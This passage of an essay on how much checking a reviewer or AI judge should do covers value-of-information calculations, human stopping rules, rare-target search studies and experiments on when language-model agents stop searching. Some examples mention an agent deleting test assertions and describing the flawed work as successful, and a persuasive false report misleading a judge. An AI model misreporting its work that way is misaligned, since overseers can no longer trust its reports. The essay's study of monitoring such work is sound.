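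In the lecture's example, each error costs 25 and each observation 1.25. The best policy is to keep observing while the probability is between 25.6% and 79.4%. In 500 simulated runs that began at 50%, all with the same hypothesis true, the decision took 2.82 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. Lowering the 20% error rate would have required extra observations that cost more than the errors they prevented. When the cost per observation doubled, the simulated decision-maker stopped sooner and made more mistakes. Above a certain cost per observation, it should not check at all. That threshold is at most the product of the error costs divided by their sum, which is 12.5 in the lecture's example and 4.76 for the test conversion.

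### The cost of deliberation

A judge also spends resources on thinking, both about the case and about what to check. Russell and Wefald treated a step of computation as an action like any other, with a cost and an expected benefit, and chose the steps with the highest estimated benefit. This approach is called rational metareasoning. Hay and colleagues, who trace it back to work by James Matheson and I. J. Good in 1968, write the value of a policy for thinking as:

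E[ max over i of μᵢ(S_N) − cN ]

Here N is the number of computations before the agent acts, c is the cost of each, S_N is what the agent knows at the end, and μᵢ is the expected value of option i given that knowledge. For a judge, the options are the verdicts, and the computations can include both checks and reasoning.

The best policy's average number of steps is therefore at most the value of perfect information divided by c. At a base rate of 4% and a cost of 1 per check, a judge should average no more than four checks. This limit applies to the average, not to each case. Hay and colleagues give the example of an agent that doesn't know whether a process succeeds one time in three or two times in three. Each success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure halves them, so alternating results keep returning the agent to its starting odds, and it can be right to continue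 every time. A judge may therefore have acted correctly even if its checks on a case have cost more than the verdict was worth at the outset.

Estimating the value of a check also takes effort, so the judge could ask whether the estimate is itself worth making, and so on without end. Rough estimates limit this problem. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that a program choosing which measurements to make could use crude estimates of their value, saving much of the computation with little loss in results. For a judge, making the estimate takes negligible effort compared with an hour-long test run, but it may take more effort than opening a ten-line file. In that case, the judge should just open the file.

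### Checks that share their errors

The two-check plan depends on the checks making independent errors. Suppose instead that, half the time, the second check repeats the first one's result, perhaps because the same quirk in the code affects both. Each check is still just as accurate on its own. At a base rate of 0.2%, two positive results now raise the probability to 6% instead of 39%, and the plan saves 0.04 instead of 0.15. If the second check repeats the first more than about 68% of the time, the plan saves nothing.

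A less accurate check can therefore be the better choice. If the second check catches only 70% of bad conversions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, but its errors are independent of the first check's, the plan saves 0.10. After a suspicious test result, reading the diff may help more than rerunning the tests, even if the judge reads diffs rather badly.

A judge that counts a repeated result as new evidence can reach a worse verdict than if it hadn't checked at all. If the second check always repeats the first, two positive results leave the probability at 3.5%. A judge that treats the checks as independent will calculate 39% and flag, which raises its expected loss to 0.27, plus the cost of both checks.

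### What should determine verification effort

The amount of checking should depend on the base rate, how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, and the accuracy, price and independence of the available checks. Each row of the table changes one number from the example with a 4% base rate, where the first check is worth 3.36.

| Change | Value of the first check |
|---|---|
| Base rate 1% instead of 4% | 0.65 |
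| A miss costs 20 instead of 100 | 0.48 |
| A false alarm costs 50 instead of 5 | 1.20 |
| The check catches 50% of bad cases instead of 90% | 1.76 |
| The check raises the alarm on 50% of good cases instead of 5% | 1.20 |

The net value of a check is the value given here minus its cost. From the second check on, the value also depends on how independent the check is of earlier ones. In the original example, the option of a second independent check adds only 0.13, because the first has already removed most of the expected loss. If the second check repeats the first one's result half the time, the option adds 0.07.

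The number of files in the case, the length of the report and the number of checks already made matter only as far as they change something in this list. For instance, a long diff may take more effort to read or be more likely to contain a fault.

### Can a judge know these numbers?

A judge rarely has the numbers this calculation needs, such as the share of conversions that are bad, how much damage a bug would do and how reliably the judge reads a diff. A precise answer calculated from guesses may be no better than the guesses.

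The objection is fairly weak for the error costs. The people who deploy the judge can set them, and the best verdict depends only on their ratio. A judge without explicit error costs still acts as if it had some. If it passes anything with less than a 5% chance of being bad, it treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Raiffa and Schlaifer made this point about statisticians who used .05 and .95 as standard cut-offs with "superstitious awe" and gave only lip service to the consequences of error. They also noted that differences between outcomes are often easier to estimate than totals. A shop owner may struggle to calculate the full profit on an order but easily estimate what ordering ten units too many would cost.

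Rough estimates are often good enough to decide whether to check. In the example with a base rate of 4%, the first check is worth 1.56 if the true loss from a miss is 50, and 3.76 if it is 200. If the true base rate is 2% or 8%, the check is worth 1.56 or 3.57. All four values are above the check's cost of 0.05. Estimates need to be more precise when a check's value is close to its cost. At a base rate of 0.2%, one check alone is worth nothing, but at 0.4% it is worth 0.11.

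A judge with a limited budget needs even less, because it only has to decide which cases to check first. Suppose three conversions have a 1%, 2% and 4% chance of being bad. One check is worth 0.65 on the first, 1.56 on the second and 3.36 on the third. A judge that halves every probability will calculate 0.20, 0.65 and 1.56, which are all too low but in the right order.

Some experiments support using estimates like these, but they tested agents that gather information, not judges. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents weighed the expected benefit of asking a user a question against the burden of answering it. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, with the largest reported gain where answering was a heavy burden. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses an estimate of how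 likely a model is to answer correctly without looking anything up. There, a correct answer is worth 1 if given immediately and a smaller amount, γ, after a search, so a model should search when γ times its chance of being right afterwards exceeds its chance of being right now. If a search would raise that chance from 80% to 95%, the model should search when γ is 0.9 and answer immediately when γ is 0.8.

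A judge may have the numbers and still not act on them. People often don't follow the best stopping rule, and *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found that telling agents the price of a call did not make them stop according to the evidence.

The objection is strongest when the judge's errors differ from case to case. If the judge halves every probability, the cases stay in the same order, but a persuasive false report lowers the judge's estimate for the case that most needs checking. If the conversion has a 4% chance of being bad and the report leads the judge to estimate 0.2%, the judge will calculate that one check is worth nothing when it is worth 3.36. Tolpin and Shimony's result does not help here, because their crude estimates still came from a sound model of the problem. The judge needs a starting probability that the report's wording cannot influence, such as the share of similar conversions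 that turned out to be bad. Past cases can also show how often further checks changed the verdict.

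## When do people stop searching, and when do they stop too soon?

People seldom calculate what another check would be worth before deciding whether to make it. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued that they usually can't, because they don't know all their options or what they would find by searching further. Instead they set a standard, search until something meets it, and stop. In 1956 Simon named this satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". For example, someone selling a house may accept the first offer above a chosen price without estimating what later buyers would pay.

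In Simon's account, people raise their standard for what is good enough when good options come easily and lower it when they don't, so a long search may end because the searcher's standard has dropped. If someone is looking for faults and the work is good, there is nothing to find, so they have to decide how much fruitless searching is enough.

### The stopping rules that people report

Nickles, Curley and Benson described four rules for ending a search for information in a 1995 working paper, and Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe added a fifth ten years later. Gerhart and Windsor (2017) define all five in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*. Under the mental list rule, a person decides in advance what to find out, such as a television's price, size and resolution, and stops when the list is complete. Under the single criterion rule, only one item matters, such as the price. Under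 the magnitude threshold, the person stops when the amount of information feels like enough. Under representational stability, the person stops when their overall picture no longer changes, for instance when two more accounts of a battle don't alter their idea of the battlefield. Under the difference threshold, the person considers only the latest item and stops when it adds nothing new, for instance when a web page repeats what previous ones said.

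Browne and colleagues (2007) gave 115 students three online search tasks. The students chose a television from a shop's website, looked for a job, and found a map of an obscure battlefield, which they later had to draw from memory. Afterwards they explained why they had stopped searching, and coders matched each explanation to a stopping rule. Gerhart and Windsor repeated the study with 124 students and slightly updated tasks. The table gives the share of students who used each rule, with the 2007 result first.

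| Rule | Television | Job | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | 55%, 54% | 55%, 50% | 12%, 6% |
| Single criterion | 16%, 24% | 12%, 17% | 3%, 6% |
| Magnitude threshold | 13%, 9% | 7%, 17% | 49%, 57% |
| Representational stability | 9%, 7% | 3%, 6% | 20%, 19% |
| Difference threshold | 0%, 6% | 1%, 2% | 7%, 11% |
| Other | 8%, 0% | 23%, 8% | 10%, 2% |

On the familiar tasks, about half the students worked through a list. On the unfamiliar one, where they could not say in advance what they needed, about half stopped when they felt they had enough. The pattern held over ten years, but the method is rough because it relies on the students' own explanations, and the three coders in the later study agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. Neither study measured whether the students stopped too soon.

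Each rule can end a search too early. In the test-conversion example, a reviewer whose list is "all files converted, all tests pass" will finish it without noticing the deleted assertions. A reviewer who waits for a stable picture may stop after nine properly converted files and miss a fault in the fortieth. The difference threshold works badly when sources copy each other, because the fourth page adds nothing even if the first three are wrong. Gerhart and Windsor suggest that more students may have used this rule in 2017 because websites had come to repeat the same material.

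People also differ in how sure they want to be. In *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, Hausmann and Läge (2008) argue that each person's desired level of confidence can explain how much information they gather.

### Paying for evidence

In the laboratory, researchers can charge people for each piece of evidence and compare their choices with the best possible rule, such as Wald's. *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Rapoport, 1988) analyses a task in which one of two hidden states produces a series of independent observations. The participant pays for each observation, and after each one either buys another or stops and chooses a state. The paper compares the optimal rule with six simpler ones, including buying a fixed number of observations and stopping after a streak of identical results.

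Experiments of this kind have repeatedly found that people depart from the optimal rule, and the simpler rules help explain why they sometimes search too long and sometimes stop too soon. Suppose a buyer starts with no opinion about whether a product is good and always reads five reviews, each of which is right 75% of the time. If the first three agree, they are already 96% likely to be right, and the buyer reads two more that can't change the majority. If the first four split evenly, the buyer stops after the fifth with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, even if reading more would take almost no effort.

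The streak rule can also make people search too much. A buyer who waits for three identical reviews in a row might see two good, one bad, two good, one bad and two good. The odds that the product is good are now 81 to 1, and the buyer is still reading, although three good reviews at the start would have ended the search at 27 to 1. A person can therefore average close to the best number of checks while checking too much on easy cases and too little on hard ones.

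People may also keep looking because they want certainty they can't get. Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards reported in 1966 that people who could either watch an uncertain event or bet on it spent too many turns watching, and so won less than they could have.

### When to leave a source

A searcher with several sources has to decide when to leave one for another. Biologists studied the same problem in animals that feed on scattered patches of food. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) covers the case where a patch yields less and less as the animal eats. If g(t) is the food gained after time t in a patch and τ is the travel time between patches, the animal's overall rate of gain is:

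R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The average rate R(t) is highest at the time t* when g′(t*) = R(t*). This means the animal should leave when its current rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole trip, including travel.

Suppose a historian finds 6√t useful documents in t minutes at an archive, and the next archive is 4 minutes away. The historian should leave after 4 minutes, when the rate of finding new documents has fallen to 1.5 a minute. That equals the overall average of 12 documents in 8 minutes, including travel. If the next archive were 9 minutes away, the historian should stay for 9 minutes and would average 1 document a minute. So a searcher should stay longer when other sources are hard to reach, and leave sooner when those sources contain a lot of useful material.

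People and animals can approximate this with simple rules. Maxwell (2020) describes one, based on how wild chickadees forage, in which the searcher gives up once a set time has passed since the last find. A rule of stopping after a set number of finds fails if the source doesn't contain that many.

The theorem fits a reviewer less well, because a reviewer is often looking for one fault rather than collecting many useful things. Suppose the conversion with a 4% chance of being bad has at most one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of the 40 files and obvious to anyone who opens the right one. The chance of finding it in the first file is 0.100%. After 39 clean files, the chance that it is in the last is 0.104%. If missing the fault counts as a loss of 100, opening either file is worth about 0.10. The yield hasn't fallen, so if the first file was worth opening, the last is too, and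 a long run of clean files is not a reason to stop.

### Rare targets

In visual search experiments, people look for a target in a display and report whether it is there. They can answer as soon as they see the target, but if they don't see it, they must decide when to stop looking and answer "absent". Psychologists use the term "quitting threshold" for the amount of searching a person does before giving up.

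Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants searched arrays somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners see, and received feedback on their answers. They missed 7% of targets when half of the arrays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that a run of correct "absent" answers makes people answer faster and faster, until they typically give up in less time than it takes to find a target.

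Real searches often involve rarer targets than that. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough not to make cancer noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine screening than in that session. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease, so the size of the problem in radiology may depend on the setting.

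How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often finds some kinds of fault may therefore still miss the kinds that almost never occur.

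### Do people quit early or demand stronger evidence?

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner attributed the misses to people quitting the search early. Another possibility is that people look at the target but want stronger evidence before they call it one. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) concluded that both happen. As targets became rarer, people answered "absent" sooner and became less willing to call an item a target, although their ability to tell targets from other items did not change.

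Eye-tracking can separate misses where the person never looked at the target from misses where they looked at it but failed to report it. In an experiment by Peltier and Becker with targets in 10% of displays, people had never looked at the target in 76% of misses.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a third explanation, that people notice many rare targets just after pressing the wrong key. Twenty people looked for a tool among up to 18 objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of targets when 50% of displays had one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. People with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%, respectively. Before corrections, the two groups' miss rates were similar, so the key seems to explain why the second group missed fewer targets in the end.

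In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, even when people could correct their answers. Their conclusion that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct them is too strong, because with ten people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to distinguish that rise from chance. Participants answered in under 3 seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so hasty key presses probably explain little of what radiologists miss.

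In a newer experiment, reported in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) removed the chance to quit for some participants. These people watched letters drift continuously across a screen and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, with no separate displays and no "absent" answers. Others searched ordinary still displays. Averaged over both versions, people found 48.4% of targets when targets were moderately common and 43.5% when they were rare, and the gap was about the same in each version. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one present in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. They found the common letter 41.4% of the time it appeared and the rare one 36.8%. Early quitting can't easily explain this difference, because a person who quits early should miss both letters.

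Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises an activation threshold, which is how promising an item must look before a person examines it. That would explain why so many misses involve targets that people never looked at. But the gaps in these experiments were only about 5 percentage points, versus 23 in the 2005 study, which compared more extreme rates. Each still display also stayed on the screen for six seconds no matter what people did, so they had little reason to hurry. The results show that rarity can cause misses without early quitting, but quitting could still cause many more when a quick answer brings the next case.

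The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets are rare, and no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. This supports the idea that people demand stronger evidence, but it doesn't exclude early quitting, because someone who examines fewer items will also find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, and so look more cautious in the totals. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for rare or common targets, and attribute most misses of rare targets to that drift.

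The dispute matters because different causes may need different fixes. A reviewer who quits early needs a reason to continue. A reviewer with a high activation threshold may go through the whole list of files and open none, because none looks suspicious enough. One who demands stronger evidence may open the right file, see the fault and dismiss it.

### After the first find

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. The radiologist William Tuddenham called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that radiologists are satisfied by finding the first abnormality and stop looking. Some researchers now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause.

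Early tests mostly went against the theory. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) review them in *Satisfaction of search*. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added an obvious artificial nodule to half of a set of chest X-rays that already contained a real abnormality. Radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there, but spent just as long on the image. In an eye-tracking study, radiologists also looked at the real abnormality for just as long. According to *How did I miss that?*, such results refuted the idea that readers quit quickly.

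Two other explanations gained acceptance. One is that a first find makes readers look for more of the same, so someone who has just found a nodule looks for nodules and overlooks a fracture. The other is that the first find uses up attention or memory that the reader needs for the rest of the image. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* and found substantial support for both, but only mixed support for early stopping.

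Total reading time can hide early stopping, though. In another of Berbaum's studies, readers of chest CT scans spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total barely changed even though they searched the rest of the scan less. The same can happen with any searcher that spends a fixed amount of effort per case, if describing the first fault takes up time that would have gone to looking for the next.

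Hollingworth and colleagues therefore measured searching separately from reporting. They hid faint faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph contained a face that was easy to see, one that was hard to see, both, or neither. Sixty people with no medical training had about 30 seconds to search each photograph. They found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, and 48.1% of the same faces in the same places when the photograph also contained an easy one. When they missed a hard face, they stopped searching after 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, and after 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one.

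People who searched longer after finding an easy face found more of the hard ones (a correlation of 0.54), and the first find interfered less with their search for hard faces (a correlation of −0.32). The second correlation is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people. It also doesn't prove that stopping early caused the misses, since careful people may both search longer and search better. The effect of an easy face was larger among eighteen radiologists, who found 68.5% of hard faces when these appeared alone and 50.0% when an easy one was also present.

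Time pressure may explain part of the disagreement with the older studies. An earlier X-ray experiment with a 30-second limit also found that readers spent less time on X-rays with two abnormalities, while Berbaum's X-ray study, which had no limit, did not. When time is short, a reader who has found something has a reason to move on to the next case.

It is less clear whether the people in the forest experiment stopped too soon. Each person saw 36 photographs with an easy face, 12 of which also had a hard one, and 24 without an easy face, 12 of which had a hard one. Once a person had found an easy face, there was therefore a one in three chance that a hard one remained, compared with one in two for a person who had rightly concluded that there was no easy face. The participants didn't know these proportions, but a lower chance of success is a good reason to search for less time. The experiment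 shows that people search less after a first find and miss more as a result. Whether they stopped too soon depends on how bad a missed face was compared with the seconds saved, and the experiment didn't assign a value to either.

### What makes people search longer

Correcting the effect of rare targets has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly and mixing in more common targets. The only remedy that made people find more of the rare targets was to have them search mostly without feedback, with occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. False alarms also rose, so the bursts may have made people readier to answer "present" as well as more thorough.

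Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study of newly trained airport screeners. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of bags, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

Feedback alone can make matters worse. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people leaned further towards "absent" when they received feedback on every trial than when they received none. This is plausible because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. During a burst, people often learn from feedback that they missed something.

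Forcing people to slow down also failed. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people penalised for answering quickly may have waited before starting to search instead of searching longer. Their own remedy was to let people correct their answers. This cut misses of the rarest targets from 27% to 10% in the group that had the option, but it helps only people who have already noticed the target.

Airports routinely use a form of the burst remedy. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether they caught them, which makes threats less rare and gives feedback on misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* examined a comparable method and found that inserting known cancers as catch trials did not lead to a larger share of cancers being detected than double screening did. Double screening is itself a safeguard, so catch trials may still be useful, but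 a second reader may be a better use of the effort.

The number of inserted cases probably matters. If 4 in 1,000 real cases are bad, raising the share to 10% takes about 107 extra bad cases per 1,000 real ones. Even at 10%, people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment without corrections missed nearly twice as many targets as at 50%. Evans and colleagues spread 50 cancers over nine months, which was enough to measure how many the radiologists missed but too few to change how they searched.

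*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards than when all carried the same reward. When reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

With a checklist, people stop searching when the list is complete rather than when they think they have seen "enough". This should help most on unfamiliar work, where few of the students in the information-search studies made their own lists. It should also help after someone finds a first fault, because the remaining items still need answers. But a checklist won't help people find faults that nobody thought to list, and a person can tick an item without looking.

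### What this predicts for other searchers

Some causes of early stopping in people have no obvious counterpart in an AI judge. A model doesn't press the wrong key out of habit, and we have no particular reason to expect its attention to drift like a bored person's. If those causes account for most misses of rare targets, we may learn little about judges from the human results. But expectations could also affect an AI judge, because any searcher that uses them to decide how hard to look should search less in three situations.

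An AI judge may stop checking too soon when faults are rare. It could learn that they are rare from its instructions, its training or earlier cases it can still see, so a run of good cases should not make a judge check less if it starts afresh on each one. Checking somewhat less is right when faults are very rare, since each check is worth less, but a judge may cut back further than that justifies.

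A searcher should also look less after a first find. A judge that only has to pass or flag is right to stop there if the fault is real and serious enough to settle the verdict. But if the first find is minor or mistaken, stopping there can leave the judge worse off than if it had not made that find. For example, a judge might notice a misnamed test file, decide that this is forgivable and pass the conversion before reaching the deleted assertions.

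Finally, a judge will probably check less once the account seems stable, whether or not the evidence that supports it comes from independent sources. For example, an agent may describe the same conversion as successful in its final report, its commit message and its code comments. A judge that has read only these three has relied entirely on the agent's own account and hasn't looked at any tests.

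## What makes an AI agent stop gathering evidence?

The most detailed experiments on when AI agents stop gathering evidence concern agents that answer questions, edit documentation or play games, not judges. Some of the findings may apply to judges, because they also have to decide after each result whether to look further, and developers often build them from the same models. But an agent looking for a fact can usually detect when it has found it, while a judge that finds no fault may have examined good work or looked in the wrong file. The agent may also be able to answer from its training, whereas a judge can't use its training to determine whether the assertions are missing from one particular test conversion.

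### Searching a source that has stopped working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested whether agents act on their own assessment of the evidence. The researchers gave seven agents questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question came with a collection of ten paragraphs, including the two needed. An agent could take up to eight actions: searching the collection, looking up a keyword in the current article or submitting an answer.

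The researchers made the source fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' collections. They ran six versions of the test. The source never failed in one version, always failed in another, recovered after one, two or three failures in three more, and failed from the third result on in the last. An agent that always gave up early, or never gave up, would do badly in some versions.

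After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result had been useful. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect what the agent did next. Every model with recorded judgments called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. But when the models first retrieved one of the needed paragraphs, most called it useful 77–98% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

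After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up all its actions on 282 of 284 questions, although it answered 114 of the 284 correctly when the researchers made it answer at that point.

To test whether agents keep searching because they expect it to help, the researchers asked three of the models, again on a discarded copy, how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering immediately. The models' estimates were wrong in different directions, and their actions didn't follow the estimates. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering.

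The basic instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. As far as the agents knew, another search had no downside, so continuing could be reasonable. The researchers therefore also tested what happened when they told the agents more.

### Separating evidence from time

When a source fails from the start, the number of useless results grows with every step. An agent that always stops at its sixth action will therefore seem to be reacting to the failures. To separate the two, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step after different evidence:

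Δ = Σ wₜ × [P(answer | all t results useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)]

"Useful" and "useless" are the agent's own judgments. The number of results so far, t, ranges from three to six, and the weights wₜ add up to 1.

For example, compare two histories in which an agent has seen five results. In the first it judged all five useless, and in the other it judged only the second result useful. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row answers in the first history and continues in the other, so its Δ is positive. An agent that always stops after five results answers in both, so its Δ is zero. An agent that tends to answer once it has seen something useful has a negative Δ.

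The researchers tested the measure on simulated agents whose stopping rules they knew. Agents that stopped by the clock or at the deadline scored about zero. An agent that stopped after five results it judged useless scored +0.38. Its score was below 1 because Δ also averages over earlier steps, where this agent would continue in both histories.

Δ cannot detect that an agent would stop gathering evidence if the test ends first. A simulated agent that waited for seven useless results before stopping scored zero because it had only eight actions. But real agents rarely stopped even when they had 16 actions. With that limit and a source that always failed, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B answered 13.

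A negative Δ can also reflect sensible behavior, since it can be reasonable to answer after finding useful evidence. A separate statistical model therefore estimated how each further useless result changed the probability of answering, holding earlier useful evidence constant. For the three smallest AI models, each further useless result lowered that probability by 1 to 2 percentage points, so these agents became no more likely to stop as useless results accumulated.

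### Telling the agent more

The researchers then tried six interventions. The table gives Δ for the four open models that received most of them.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
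| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Allowing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer from memory made little difference to their success. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when allowed to do so, but without regard to the evidence. When the source recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real results.

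With a stated budget, the agents knew that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. A counter showed how many actions remained. The three smallest models now answered more often, but on a failing source they gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many calls on the failing source but were not right more often.

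Next, the researchers added a stopping rule to the instructions, telling agents to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it. The other two open models often answered early, regardless of their judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed the rule only partly, and answered 57% of questions on the failing source.

In the price condition, each call lost the agent 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. The three smallest models still waited for the deadline. Haiku answered almost every question, and its average success across the six versions rose from 52% to 66%, its highest under any condition tested. But it was about as likely to answer after a short run of failures as after a long one. High success therefore doesn't show that an agent stops for the right reason. A judge that always gives its verdict after three checks could score well on a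 benchmark where three checks are enough and do badly elsewhere.

The researchers used the running count to test whether agents lose track of their own judgments. At every step, they wrote the latest judgment and the number of consecutive useless results into the conversation, and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative in all three models tested.

### The rule that the harness enforces

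In the last intervention, the harness (the software around the model) removed the search tools once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, so the agent could only submit an answer. This was the only condition in which Δ was positive for every model.

That result is partly true by definition, because the harness itself stops agents after five useless results. The more important finding is that the first five interventions didn't reliably produce the same pattern. Each gave the model more information or another instruction but still relied on the model to turn its judgments into a decision, which most of the models didn't do.

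Enforcement also raised success by 3 to 10 percentage points across the six versions of the test for the four open models and Haiku. Doubling the budget hardly changed when the harness stopped the agents. Some of the gain came from making agents answer. The researchers measured this by running the rule on random "useless" signals that were as frequent as the model's own. By that comparison, the timing of the stop accounted for about a quarter of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B and four-fifths for Qwen3-8B. A crude program that counted words shared between the question and the result did about as well as the agents' own judgments, probably because paragraphs from unrelated questions are easy to recognise.

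The stopping rule lowers success when the agent would have found useful results by continuing. When the source recovered after five failures, enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%, because it ended the search just before the useful results arrived. The right threshold depends on how often sources recover and when.

Forcing a judge to give a verdict would probably help less than forcing these agents to answer did. Haiku could often answer from memory, but a judge whose tools have failed would have only the agent's report to go on. Switching to another tool makes more sense. The researchers tested this too, by adding a slower, more expensive backup search that always worked. When the main search failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Disabling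 the failed tool after five useless results raised Llama's success on these questions from 5% to 22%.

### A partial exception and a replication

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its stopping partly on the evidence. The researchers had not saved most of its judgments, so they compared a source that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result on. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source failed from the start. It answered 69 of 100 questions on the source that always failed. But on the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, Sonnet used up its budget 45% of the time when it ran without the rule. Enforcing the rule raised its success on the failing source from 40% to 51%, but produced no clear gain across all six versions.

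The exception comes from an exploratory analysis of 100 questions, but it suggests that stronger models may handle this decision better. The main pattern is well supported for the open models. The researchers registered their predictions about Δ in advance, and all of them held on 300 new questions. They also made failures harder to recognise by returning paragraphs on the right topic that lacked the answer. Agents then called 76–97% of the results useless, and after five such judgments answered on 5–21% of questions. This version is closer to a judge's situation because a file that doesn't settle the verdict is usually still related to the case.

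### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, found the opposite error. They built SeekBench, a benchmark that examines each step of a search agent's work as well as its final answer. They applied it to 28,493 runs by agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The agents' developers had trained four of them to search using reinforcement learning.

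A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each search query with the documents it returned and made two yes-or-no ratings. Q is 1 if the documents seem to contain the answer, and C is 1 if they are clear, for example because they don't describe two films with the same title. The state of the evidence is the sum:

E = C + Q

An E of 2 means good evidence, 1 means partial and 0 means poor. Shao and colleagues call an agent overconfident if it gives a final answer without ever reaching good evidence. GPT-4.1-mini's labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

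However, the instructions are to rate each result against the search query, not the original question. If the question is how old a film's director is, a page that names the director fully answers a first query about who directed the film, but leaves the question open. Each result is also rated on its own, so two pages that together answer the question may both count as insufficient. The scores can therefore make the evidence look better or worse than it was.

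*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites SeekBench for the finding that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5% of runs. That figure appears in an appendix to the SeekBench paper, but the paper's main results put overconfident answers at 35.3% for the same group of agents, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model. The paper doesn't explain why the 76.5% and 35.3% figures differ. They would agree if the 76.5% counted only runs that ended in an answer, and if about 46% of runs did, but this is a guess. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because the paper defines it explicitly.

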